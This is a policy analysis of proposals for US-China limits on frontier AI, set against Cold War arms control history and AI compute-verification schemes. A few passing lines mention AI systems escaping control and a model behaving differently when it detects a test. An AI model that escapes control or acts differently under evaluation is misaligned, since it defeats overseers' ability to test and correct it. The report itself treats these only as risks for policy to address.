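The burden of proof matters even more. Scholefield and colleagues contrast the researcher Luca Righetti, who assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so a threshold that requires developers to prove safety could work as a ban for years. The same threshold might never stop any developer if officials had to prove danger instead.

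The third proposal goes by the most names. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and also known as Plan A, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. According to an interview with him (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), an American president in the scenario has to decide whether to seek the deal in 2028 or 2029. The world then stops all new training runs, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, and restarts them after long negotiations, with companies publishing their algorithms.

 

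In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), both countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate and pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts.

Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's recommendation of a "verified slowdown", while Semafor called the plan a "temporary pause". A reader would not guess the plan's contents from either name. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that software progress would pause from about 2030 while the world's computing power grew roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. In the scenario, the economy also grows by about 85% in a single year. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group had put careful analysis ahead of persuasion and would probably annoy people "due to clumsy framing".

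The AI Futures Project contrasts its Plan A with "Plan S", a complete stop. But the versions of Plan S that it likes best would also resume development after several years, and Plan A lets its own pause continue indefinitely if nobody works out how to keep AI under control. The plans differ more in what they allow in the meantime. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives personal guesses by one of the plan's authors that a ten-year slowdown would have a 95% chance of leading to a great future under a well-run Plan A, but 50% under crude compute caps. The guess for no slowdown is 20%.

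### Who decides that a pause is over

In March 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, put five questions to people who want a pause. *A bilateral AI pause?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted them. His first question was what the United States and China would have to achieve before a pause could end, who would decide whether they had achieved it, and what would happen if only one of them thought so.

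Finke's July 2026 paper separates a relaxation condition, which raises the limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. Finke examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that named a goal that would end the whole treaty once achieved. They mainly covered a state that wanted to leave early, so AI negotiators have little to copy. Finke rated the possible conditions as follows.

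| Condition | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |

Everyone can tell when a pause with a fixed end date is over, but the date doesn't measure whether AI has become safer. A pause that lasts "until it is safe" tracks the risk better but leaves far more room for dispute about when it should end. Even a clear condition may be impossible to meet. Negotiators could require mathematical proof that a system is safe, but Finke notes that many developers treat such proof as unattainable, so a pause with that condition would look like a ban to them.

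Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre.

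The rule for deadlock may matter more than the condition for lifting the limit. Suppose state A thinks AI is safe enough to lift the limit and state B disagrees. Under an open-ended pause, the limit stays until both agree to lift it, so B can keep it in place. If the agreement instead expires unless both renew it, A can end the limit by refusing to renew. A cautious government should prefer the first rule, and a government that fears being bound indefinitely should prefer the second, even if both texts use the word "pause".

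The answer to Ball's question depends on the version of MIRI's draft. Under the version by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could block a change to the training limit. The version published by If Anyone Builds It gives the decision to a majority of a 15-member council, so the two countries could both want to raise the limit and still be outvoted.

The moratorium on commercial whaling shows that a temporary limit can last for decades. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits at zero and promised to review the decision by 1990. Supporters of whaling have never won the three-quarters majority needed to change the limits, so the moratorium is still in force. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

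Plan A leaves the decision to bargaining. In one episode of the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents argue over a risky training method, threaten each other and then agree to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, objects that governments sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes this way, and would hesitate to sign one that had no procedure for settling them. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but still thought the arrangement was better than none.

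Ball also asked about enforcement. He asked whether Washington would need to stop Americans from investing in AI abroad or revoke researchers' passports to keep them from leaving, and how advocates would justify measures common in autocracies. He also asked whether the agreement would have to be global. MIRI would seek nearly universal membership and deny advanced chips to countries outside the treaty, which would leave emigrating researchers with little advanced hardware to work with. Plan A rejects surveillance of researchers. It accepts that algorithms would leak and relies on chip controls instead. Both proposals would still require intrusive controls on hardware.

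### The test moratorium and the nuclear freeze

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for one year once talks on a test ban began that October. He would renew the suspension each year if the Soviet Union also stopped testing and the talks made progress. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice in early November and then stopped too. The three governments had only exchanged political statements, and had no treaty or inspectors.

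Eisenhower let the American suspension of nuclear testing expire at the end of 1959, saying that the United States was free to test but would give notice first. In practice, the American pause continued for another twenty months. The Soviet Union had promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and nobody had settled whether a French test released the Soviet Union from its pledge. The Soviet Union cited the French tests when it resumed testing in September 1961. It exploded dozens of devices within about two months, a series that must have taken long preparation.

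The experience discredited the word "moratorium" as well as the arrangement. In March 1962 President Kennedy said the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Yet in June 1963 he made another pledge without inspectors, promising not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. He did not call it a moratorium, but it also covered different tests. The earlier suspension had included underground tests, which were hard to detect, while the new pledge covered only atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect from a distance.

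In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg called for "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons". The idea became so popular that opponents borrowed the word. In 1982 President Reagan backed a rival Senate resolution for a freeze "at equal and sharply reduced levels", under which the United States could keep building weapons until it and the Soviet Union had negotiated cuts. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but added a condition that would cancel the freeze if reductions did not follow within a reasonable time. The Senate rejected a freeze that autumn, and the two governments never adopted one.

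The nuclear freeze campaign may still have influenced the arms limits that the Reagan administration did adopt. Drawing on interviews with Reagan's officials, the historian Lawrence Wittner writes in Boston Review that they organised a speaking campaign against the freeze while softening their own language. They called their new negotiations "strategic arms reduction" talks, and Reagan told protesters, "I'm with you." Reagan also proposed removing all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, the "zero option", though some officials later said they had expected Moscow to refuse. Mikhail Gorbachev eventually agreed to eliminate these missiles, and a 1987 treaty made the commitment binding.

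Wittner credits public pressure for the agreement, partly because Congress would not fund new missiles without serious arms talks. Gorbachev's rise to power explains the timing at least as well. Either way, the name "freeze" helped create pressure for an agreement, though the one that followed was not a freeze.

### What voters choose

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters through opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents had to choose between pairs of policies. "Standards" meant compulsory safety and security measures for the most advanced models, including safeguards against bioweapons and loss of human control. "No regulation" left users responsible for illegal activity. The "ban" was the temporary bar on more powerful systems.

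| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or the ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| The ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the same ban was three times as high when the alternative was no regulation. In a parallel question about local data centres, support for an identically worded ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, but 38% when it was data centres with safeguards. A supporter and an opponent of a ban could each quote an accurate figure from this survey and give opposite impressions.

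In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. This is also a prohibition with an exit condition, but it got far more support than the "ban" did when respondents chose between the ban and standards. The name may have contributed, but the survey did not test the same rule under two names. The statement also applied only to AI smarter than humans, not to all AI "more powerful than today's", and respondents could agree with it without giving up another policy.

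PauseAI cites surveys in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported a pause, while the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour and 25% against in 2023. The survey questions differed, so the gap doesn't show how much any one word affects support.

The polling also measures the views of voters, not of the governments that would have to sign. The options the AI Policy Institute gave respondents concerned domestic rules and did not mention a treaty with China, foreign inspectors or the drawbacks of waiting. Three months after 82% of respondents backed holding off on smarter-than-human AI, Trump ruled out slowing AI development.

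## How can disclosure and verification avoid looking like espionage?

Whatever governments call a limit on AI, they have to check that it is being followed, and the information that proves compliance can also help a rival. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also learns how much computing power the country has and where to aim a missile. Nuclear negotiators struggled with the same problem for decades. They changed both what inspectors could see and what governments called the inspections.

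### The Soviet objection

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The United States would give up national control in stages, once the system of checks was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and establishing methods of enforcing the ban afterwards. *The politics of verification*, a 1980s study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without controls, while the Soviet Union thought inspection without disarmament was spying.

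The Soviet objection had a military basis. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would give the other plans of its military sites and let it photograph them from the air. According to SIPRI, American leaders sincerely feared a surprise attack, but their bombers also lacked accurate target locations in the Soviet Union, which the photographs would have supplied. *Eisenhower presents his "Open Skies" plan* recounts that Khrushchev called the idea an "espionage plot". The friendly name did not help because the flights would have done the spying he feared.

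The Soviet Union was more willing to let inspectors watch weapons being destroyed than count the ones that remained. In 1961 the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin supported strict control over disarmament but rejected "control over armaments". Counting the remaining weapons reveals a country's strength, but without a count nobody can tell whether it has kept more than it agreed to. A cap on AI training raises the same problem, because countries would keep most of their chips and inspectors would have to check them.

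Both governments also used inspection as a tactic. President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and his chief negotiator thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would refuse. The Soviet Union did not always oppose inspectors. SIPRI cites a compilation in which six of nine Soviet verification proposals included intrusive measures, compared with 20 of 22 American ones. When a senator suggested that Americans might not want communists in their defence plants, the former CIA director William Colby agreed that the aircraft maker Lockheed would not like visits from Soviet colonels.

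### Satellites as "national technical means"

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other from space without permission. The Soviet Union first called this illegal, then dropped its objection in 1963 without explanation. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* suggests that the Soviet government had realised how useful its own satellites would be. American silence probably helped too. From 1961 until 1978 the US government did not officially admit that it was photographing Soviet territory, so Soviet leaders never had to publicly defend tolerating it.

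The 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) called this practice "national technical means of verification". Under Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), each party uses these means to check the other, and neither may interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal weapons from them. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), a paper by an analyst at the RAND research organisation, attributes the word "technical" to the Soviet side.

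The phrase "national technical means" let Soviet leaders say, truthfully, that they had admitted no foreign inspectors, and let American leaders claim that they did not have to trust Moscow. Each government used its own satellites, radars and listening stations, and no treaty specified which of these counted. Washington did not want to list its secret systems, and Americans who took part in the talks said that Moscow would not recognise American listening posts in third countries.

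The satellites still spied under this design, and their photographs remained a main source for American nuclear targeting. A reassuring phrase can therefore succeed without being strictly true, at least if both sides gain from the practice and neither can easily prevent it. But American demands changed along with the wording. Perry notes that Washington officially pressed for on-site inspection until 1970. The agreement Moscow accepted did not include it.

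The missing definition later caused a dispute over telemetry, the performance data that a missile transmits during a test flight. The 1979 SALT II treaty let each side encrypt its telemetry except when this "impedes verification", but did not specify which data the other side needed. The Soviet Union encrypted more and more, and in 1984 President Reagan accused it of a violation.

### Inspectors in both countries

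The 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated intermediate-range missiles, finally brought large numbers of inspectors into the United States and the Soviet Union. That March, the United States had proposed inspections at any time and place. According to a recollection in the Foreign Service Journal (2012), parts of the Reagan administration wanted no treaty and argued for such inspections because they were unrealistic. Mikhail Gorbachev then surprised the Americans by accepting the idea, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

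The espionage objection evidently came from whichever side was about to receive inspectors, and now the Americans were worried about spies. Under the broad inspection rights they had drafted, Soviet inspectors could have demanded entry to a breakfast cereal factory. A White House official called this the "Fruit Loops problem", as the chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, recalls in ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016). In August, Washington cut back its own plan. Its spokespeople said that a total ban was easier to police than a limit, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger also warned that the Soviet Union might use inspections to "acquire a great deal more of our technology" (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*).

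Under the final treaty, each government could say that its own officers were doing the same things in the other country that foreign officers were doing at home. Ten-person teams could visit listed sites, always with escorts from the host country. Harahan (2019), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, counts 130 sites in the Soviet Union and its allies and 31 in the United States and western Europe. Up to 30 inspectors could also live beside one missile plant in each country for as long as 13 years, watching the gates day and night. At the Soviet plant in Votkinsk, Americans could open a few missile canisters a year to check that they held permitted missiles and not banned ones.

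One of the last disputes was almost purely about appearances. Soviet inspectors would be able to look inside any container big enough for the smallest stage of the American Pershing missile. Glitman insisted on the same rule for the Soviet SS-20 because he did not think Congress would accept a visible inequality, although he knew his inspectors could already look inside containers big enough for a small Soviet cruise missile. The Soviet negotiator agreed once he understood that Glitman wanted "to be able to say" the two rights matched. The Americans seem to have gained little extra access, so this dispute is better evidence for the value of wording than the treaty as a whole is, because the treaty also depended on Gorbachev's new policy.

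### Limits on what inspectors may see

Nuclear safeguards took another approach, using objective methods instead of giving inspectors unrestricted access to a country's industry. The standard safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from the early 1970s. *International Safeguards* explains that it was a compromise between governments that wanted intrusive checks, most of which would not be subject to them, and governments that wanted to protect their nuclear industries. West German companies, for instance, feared that inspectors would pass their designs to competitors.

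Under these agreements, a government could claim that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was measuring uranium and plutonium, not studying its factories. Inspectors check the accounts of declared material, weigh and sample it at agreed "strategic points", and use seals and cameras between visits. They must also avoid "undue interference" in civilian work.

That claim was largely true, and the system failed in Iraq partly for that reason. During the 1980s inspectors regularly checked declared material at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre while Iraq worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings at the same complex. The IAEA discovered the programme's size only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 it introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. An inspection system can fit a reassuring description because it keeps inspectors away from what they most need to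 see.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention tries to keep inspections from looking like espionage through "managed access". According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a member can request a challenge inspection at any facility in another member's territory, declared or not. The host must receive the inspectors but can negotiate what they see. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular substances are present. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

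A defence minister could therefore say that the country had opened its sites without giving up its secrets. Britain had tested the approach at its own military bases before the treaty was finished, so officials had some reason to believe this. Managed access helped make the right of inspection acceptable in principle, but no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well it would work after a real accusation.

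### New START and the return of the objection

New START, which took effect in 2011, combined several of these methods. The United States and Russia could each make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile, and the host opened its nose to show how many warheads it carried. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. The two sides made more than 300 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices about the movement and status of their weapons.

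Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged telemetry from up to five missile tests a year, in equal numbers, and the testing country chose which tests. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, said that verifying the treaty did not require telemetry because the treaty did not limit the features that telemetry helps to measure. She presented the exchange as a way to promote openness and confidence. Russia had resisted sharing telemetry, partly because it was testing new missiles while the United States was mostly testing old ones. Letting each country choose what to share made an unequal exchange easier to accept, but it also made the data less useful.

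None of this protected the inspections once relations collapsed. When President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he accused the West of helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases and said it was absurd to expect Russia to let Americans inspect such sites. The treaty's words and procedures were the same as in 2011, but the likely use of anything an inspector learned had changed. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement.

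### A ladder of disclosure

A government can also tell its rival things without admitting any inspectors. The steps below run roughly from the least revealing to the most.

| Step | What a government reveals | Arms control example | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Nothing until someone uses it | Moscow–Washington line, 1963 | A contact point in each government |
| Incident notice | An event that has already happened | 1971 agreement to report nuclear accidents | Notice that a system has escaped control |
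| Advance notice | A plan and its timing | Notice of military exercises, 1975 | Notice of a large training run |
| Shared test methods | How it measures a danger | Joint measurement of nuclear tests, 1988 | Tests for help with biological weapons |
| Shared results | What it found out about its own systems | New START telemetry | Results for an unreleased model |

The US-China incident channel of September 2026 is so far a hotline, since neither government has said what it must report.

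The 1975 Helsinki Final Act shows how limited a first disclosure commitment can be. Governments agreed, on a voluntary basis, to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. For the Soviet Union, this applied only to exercises in a strip along its European borders. In 1981 it announced a huge exercise, Zapad, without giving the number of troops, and the United States accused it of breaking its political commitment.

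The rules then became stricter, although Soviet suspicion remained. During talks in Stockholm, a Soviet military journal dismissed Western proposals for more openness as "legitimized espionage". Yet in September 1986 the Soviet Union accepted the Stockholm Document, which Harahan describes. For exercises of more than 17,000 troops, governments had to give 42 days' notice and invite observers from all 35 signatories. They also could not refuse challenge inspections, up to a small limit for each country. Five inspections took place in 1987. A decade of harmless notices may have made the later duties easier to accept, but Gorbachev had also come to power by then.

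The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement allowed the American and Soviet navies to keep watching each other but set rules to make it safer. Their ships had been following and sometimes hitting each other. The agreement required ships on surveillance to keep a safe distance, banned mock attacks, and required a few days' notice of dangerous activities such as missile firings. Officers from both navies met every year to go through complaints. Because the agreement treated surveillance as normal and regulated only its dangers, it avoided the argument about whether surveillance was legitimate.

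The US-China Defense Telephone Link shows that a crisis channel can fail even after both governments have set it up. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the line. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recounts that the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

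The equipment worked, so the failure was political. For Chinese officials, answering would have meant talking calmly to a government that had just destroyed a Chinese aircraft, and calling the line a "crisis" channel did not make that easier. Regular use might make it easier. Operators on the Moscow–Washington hotline exchange test messages every hour, so sending one is not in itself a sign of weakness. An AI channel that carried routine technical news each week would give officials practice and make a call during an emergency less of a concession.

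Sharing test methods can help states agree on verification. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground tests but had argued ever since about how to measure them. They agreed on new verification rules and ratified the treaty in 1990. The joint measurements gave both sides new evidence, which did more than further reassurances could have.

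Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve topics for US-China talks on AI. The seven former American officials who had negotiated with China gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Both groups are tiny and drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the more pessimistic one had experience of official talks. Kimmel suggests starting with exchanges of information that demand little of either side, about threats both governments fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

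### Checking AI without seeing the model

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with chips, because inspectors can count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple version that could begin immediately. A government declares its data centres, and foreign inspectors visit them, count the chips and install cameras to detect whether any are removed. Monitoring the few factories that make advanced chips helps confirm the total. A government could truthfully say that the inspectors see hardware and not software, though it would still reveal where its computing power is.

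Another option is a chip that reports its own rough location, so that inspectors would not have to visit the host. But the owner then has to trust the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after American legislators proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. A finished chip is so complex that nobody can inspect all of it without destroying it, so calling the feature "location verification" is unlikely to reassure a Chinese buyer.

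In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues prefer monitoring hardware that does one job and sits outside the AI chip, for example in a data centre's network equipment. It does not need the most advanced manufacturing, and engineers from both countries could examine it or build it together in an older type of factory. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install.

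This hardware would work with a neutral data centre that the rival governments build, guard and inspect together. The check would have four steps.

1. While a model is training, the monitoring hardware produces "cryptographic commitments", short strings of characters that fix what the data were without revealing them, rather like a sealed envelope with a date on it.
2. The country under inspection later sends the real code and data, in encrypted form, to the neutral data centre.
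3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the earlier commitments. They then run agreed checks, such as repeating part of the training to see whether the declared amount of computation was correct.
4. Only the result comes out, for instance that the run stayed below the cap. Neither government sees the other's code, data or model.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried something similar with nuclear material. From 1996 to 2002 they worked on a device that would measure a sealed container and show only whether it held plutonium with the agreed properties. They built prototypes but never put the system into use. Diplomats are still practising for talks on verifying nuclear warheads. In April 2026 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation brought together 25 people from every UN regional group to simulate them (VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026)).

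Harack and colleagues assess what governments could verify now and what they could verify after a serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
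| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A training cap belongs in the fourth row, and the Shenzhen understanding on military AI belongs in the last. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the timetable. They write that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research, and that computing facilities both sides trust are "a tall order". Scher worked on both reports and on MIRI's draft treaty, so the two reports are not fully independent.

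Verification does not have to be perfect to be useful. In the earlier two-state example, a one-in-three chance of detection was enough to make cheating not worth the risk. Glitman remembers his team going round in circles in 1987, closing one loophole after another, until it accepted that it could not make its plan any better.

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready, so governments that wanted a cap soon would have to accept more people on site. The earliest AI agreements would therefore look most like espionage, while later ones could rely more on sealed hardware. A government can reduce the problem now by keeping its AI data centres away from secret military equipment, as Harack and colleagues recommend.

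### Proof over promises

Reassuring words can work even when the design doesn't make them true. The term "national technical means" succeeded while the satellites it referred to went on spying. But reassurance is more likely to depend on design when inspections need the host's cooperation, as most AI verification does. A satellite can find a data centre and estimate its power supply, but it can't see what the chips are computing. A government that must admit inspectors will want to know exactly what information they can take away.

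Some Chinese experts make a similar argument. Dong (2026), who works at Tsinghua University, objects in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that American institutions write most of the standards for judging dangerous models and that American companies build the models being judged. Dong thinks terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that give export controls "a respectable name". Softer wording from the US government would not answer this complaint about framing.

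Dong also concedes that an open Chinese safety pledge offers Washington little reassurance without outside checks. Dong would have states cooperate before they trust each other, reversing the usual advice, since Cold War arms control used satellites, seismic stations and inspections because neither side trusted the other. For AI, Dong wants tests that third parties can repeat, tamper-evident records of what a model did, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about its weights or data. Dong admits that the choice of red lines and test data would remain political. Checks would also have to be continuous and jointly designed, because companies update models quickly and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

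Dong's article is an academic's opinion, not an offer from Beijing. Kimmel thinks the Chinese government hesitates to offer the transparency arms control requires and would rather reach nuclear parity than negotiate from a weaker position. The Soviet Union was similarly cautious. Open Skies was more dangerous for the weaker side, and the Soviets accepted close inspection only after they had caught up. China may therefore need stronger protection for its secrets than the United States, at least while its models are behind. Developing one monitoring device together would show how serious both governments are, because their engineers would have to agree on what it can detect before either country installed it.

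## Do power and interest matter more than wording?

A jointly developed monitoring device could ease fears of espionage, but it would not give either government a reason to want a limit on AI. Sceptics about framing think whether governments accept a limit depends almost entirely on whether they have such a reason. In their view, governments accept obligations that suit their interests, and strong governments get better terms than weak ones, whatever words the diplomats choose.

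### Treaties that ask for little

By the 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists had noticed that governments usually keep their treaties, even though they seldom face punishment for breaking them. They concluded that most breaches come from vague rules or a lack of capacity, and that help and discussion work better than sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that this record proves little, because governments choose which treaties to make. They compare these governments to a school orchestra that still makes few mistakes after losing 75% of its rehearsals. The rehearsals may be useless, or the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

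Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Suppose no company plans an AI training run above 10²⁷ operations in the next two years. A two-year cap at 10²⁸ would have no depth. Governments would readily sign it and fully comply, and commentators might mistakenly attribute this to its reassuring title.

In a simple trade model, deeper treaties are harder to keep because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as tariff cuts get bigger. Two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each threatens to retaliate if the other cheats. Threatening two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut. The largest cut that any threat can sustain is about 37%, which requires the threat of permanent retaliation.

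Downs and colleagues found that most American arms control agreements since 1945 were shallow. The 1972 interim agreement on missiles froze launchers on land when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had started. SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Even the Montreal Protocol may have mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already willing to make, since most came before ratification. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, adds that governments are cautious partly because they are often unsure how much a commitment will burden them.

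The INF Treaty and START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, were clearly deeper. Downs and colleagues reply that these agreements are hard to judge because the comparison is with a Soviet system that no longer exists. This reply fits START I better than the INF Treaty, which the two governments signed four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty was also ambitious, but its parties broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and one Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than Tokyo had announced.

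Downs and colleagues wrote about enforcement and did not test wording. Their argument still matters because a signature on a shallow treaty, one that requires states to do little they wouldn't have done anyway, is poor evidence that its wording persuaded anyone. The US-China incident channel of September 2026 has almost no depth, while MIRI's draft treaty would be extremely deep.

Depth is hard to measure, though, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without a treaty. A sceptic who looks only at the outcome can call any successful treaty shallow. To avoid this, researchers would have to record each government's plans before negotiations begin.

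### China and the arms control "struggle"

McGuire applies similar reasoning to AI in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, wrote the article for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May 2026 summit. McGuire argues that Beijing would treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which Chinese military strategists have described as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. McGuire also argues that China's promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches is not a template, because neither country would willingly give up AI in any other military field.

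McGuire therefore wants to change China's situation, not the wording of American proposals. Tighter export controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, and Beijing might then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides. McGuire rejects the two alternatives: letting China catch up and hoping for good faith, or waiting for a disaster that frightens both governments.

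The Chinese military did use the word "struggle" in a 2013 book, *The Science of Military Strategy*. According to the translated excerpts in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2015), the book describes nuclear arms control as an important way for large nuclear powers to defend their superiority and weaken rivals. But the same passage also says that arms control helps prevent nuclear war and saves money, and the book says that China should take on its proper share of responsibility. McGuire's article leaves out these more favourable points. "Struggle" (*douzheng*) is also a common word in Chinese official language, where it is used for fighting corruption too.

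The book's advice poses a problem for McGuire's plan. Because China's nuclear forces are small, the book recommends being very cautious about joining negotiations and building up strength first so that China can take the initiative later. If Chinese leaders think about AI in the same way, a wider American lead could make them postpone talks. McGuire could respond that the Soviet Union made large concessions when it was weak, but McGuire also reports that Chinese strategists partly blame those concessions for Soviet decline.

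Some evidence suggests that weakness can make limits attractive to China. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order?* found that Chinese military strategists tended to see rules for cyberspace as a contest between great powers. But they showed some interest in cyber arms control, and their awareness of China's vulnerability and of superior American capabilities could give China more reason to accept rules.

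Hiim and Trøan (2021), in *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, surveyed a decade of Chinese writing and found that many experts regarded American arms control proposals as a trap to lock in American superiority and win the moral high ground. At the time, China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads and the United States had about 3,800. Hiim and Trøan thought Washington would have to offer something substantial, such as limits on missile defence. They also thought the forum mattered, because Chinese leaders would find it politically difficult to give in to American pressure, but an initiative involving all five permanent members of the UN Security Council would be harder for them to ignore.

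Not all Chinese scholars conclude that China should stay out of arms control. Wu, of Renmin University in Beijing, agrees in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* that one purpose of arms control is to limit an opponent and steer competition towards one's own strengths. But Wu also credits the Cold War agreements with keeping the world broadly stable, and expects that China will probably have to join some form of arms control before long. Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, describes China's traditional approach as that of the weaker party, which puts military development and secrecy ahead of reassurance. That approach is becoming harder to sustain as China's arsenal grows.

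China's official position combines reluctance about nuclear limits with support for other binding treaties. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) calls on the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals to cut first and supports letting each country decide for itself how open to be. It treats openness about intentions as more useful than openness about numbers. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) points out that the Chinese paper explained little about why China was expanding its own arsenal.

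Yet the same white paper reports that China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian factories. The paper also supports a binding protocol to verify the ban on biological weapons. China therefore does not reject foreign inspectors or legal duties in principle. A sceptic would say that China accepts them where they limit its defence little, since chemical weapons matter much less to its defence than nuclear ones. The chemical convention also applies the same ban to every member, so it does not preserve any country's lead.

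### Whose "strategic stability"?

Framing can also help a strong state get its way. Arms control theorists of the 1960s wanted what became known as strategic stability, in which neither superpower gains by striking first because the other could still retaliate. Cameron (2025) argues in *Negotiating Primacy* that the United States kept this phrase, changed its meaning, and used it to shape START I in its own favour.

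In 1980 the Soviet Union had about 75% of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles, mostly in fixed silos that an attacker could target. The United States had 24% of its warheads on land and half on submarines, which are much harder to find. Reagan did not mention stability when he first proposed the START talks in 1981. By the following spring the nuclear freeze movement was gaining support, and Secretary of State Alexander Haig wanted a proposal that would put Reagan "on the side of the Angels".

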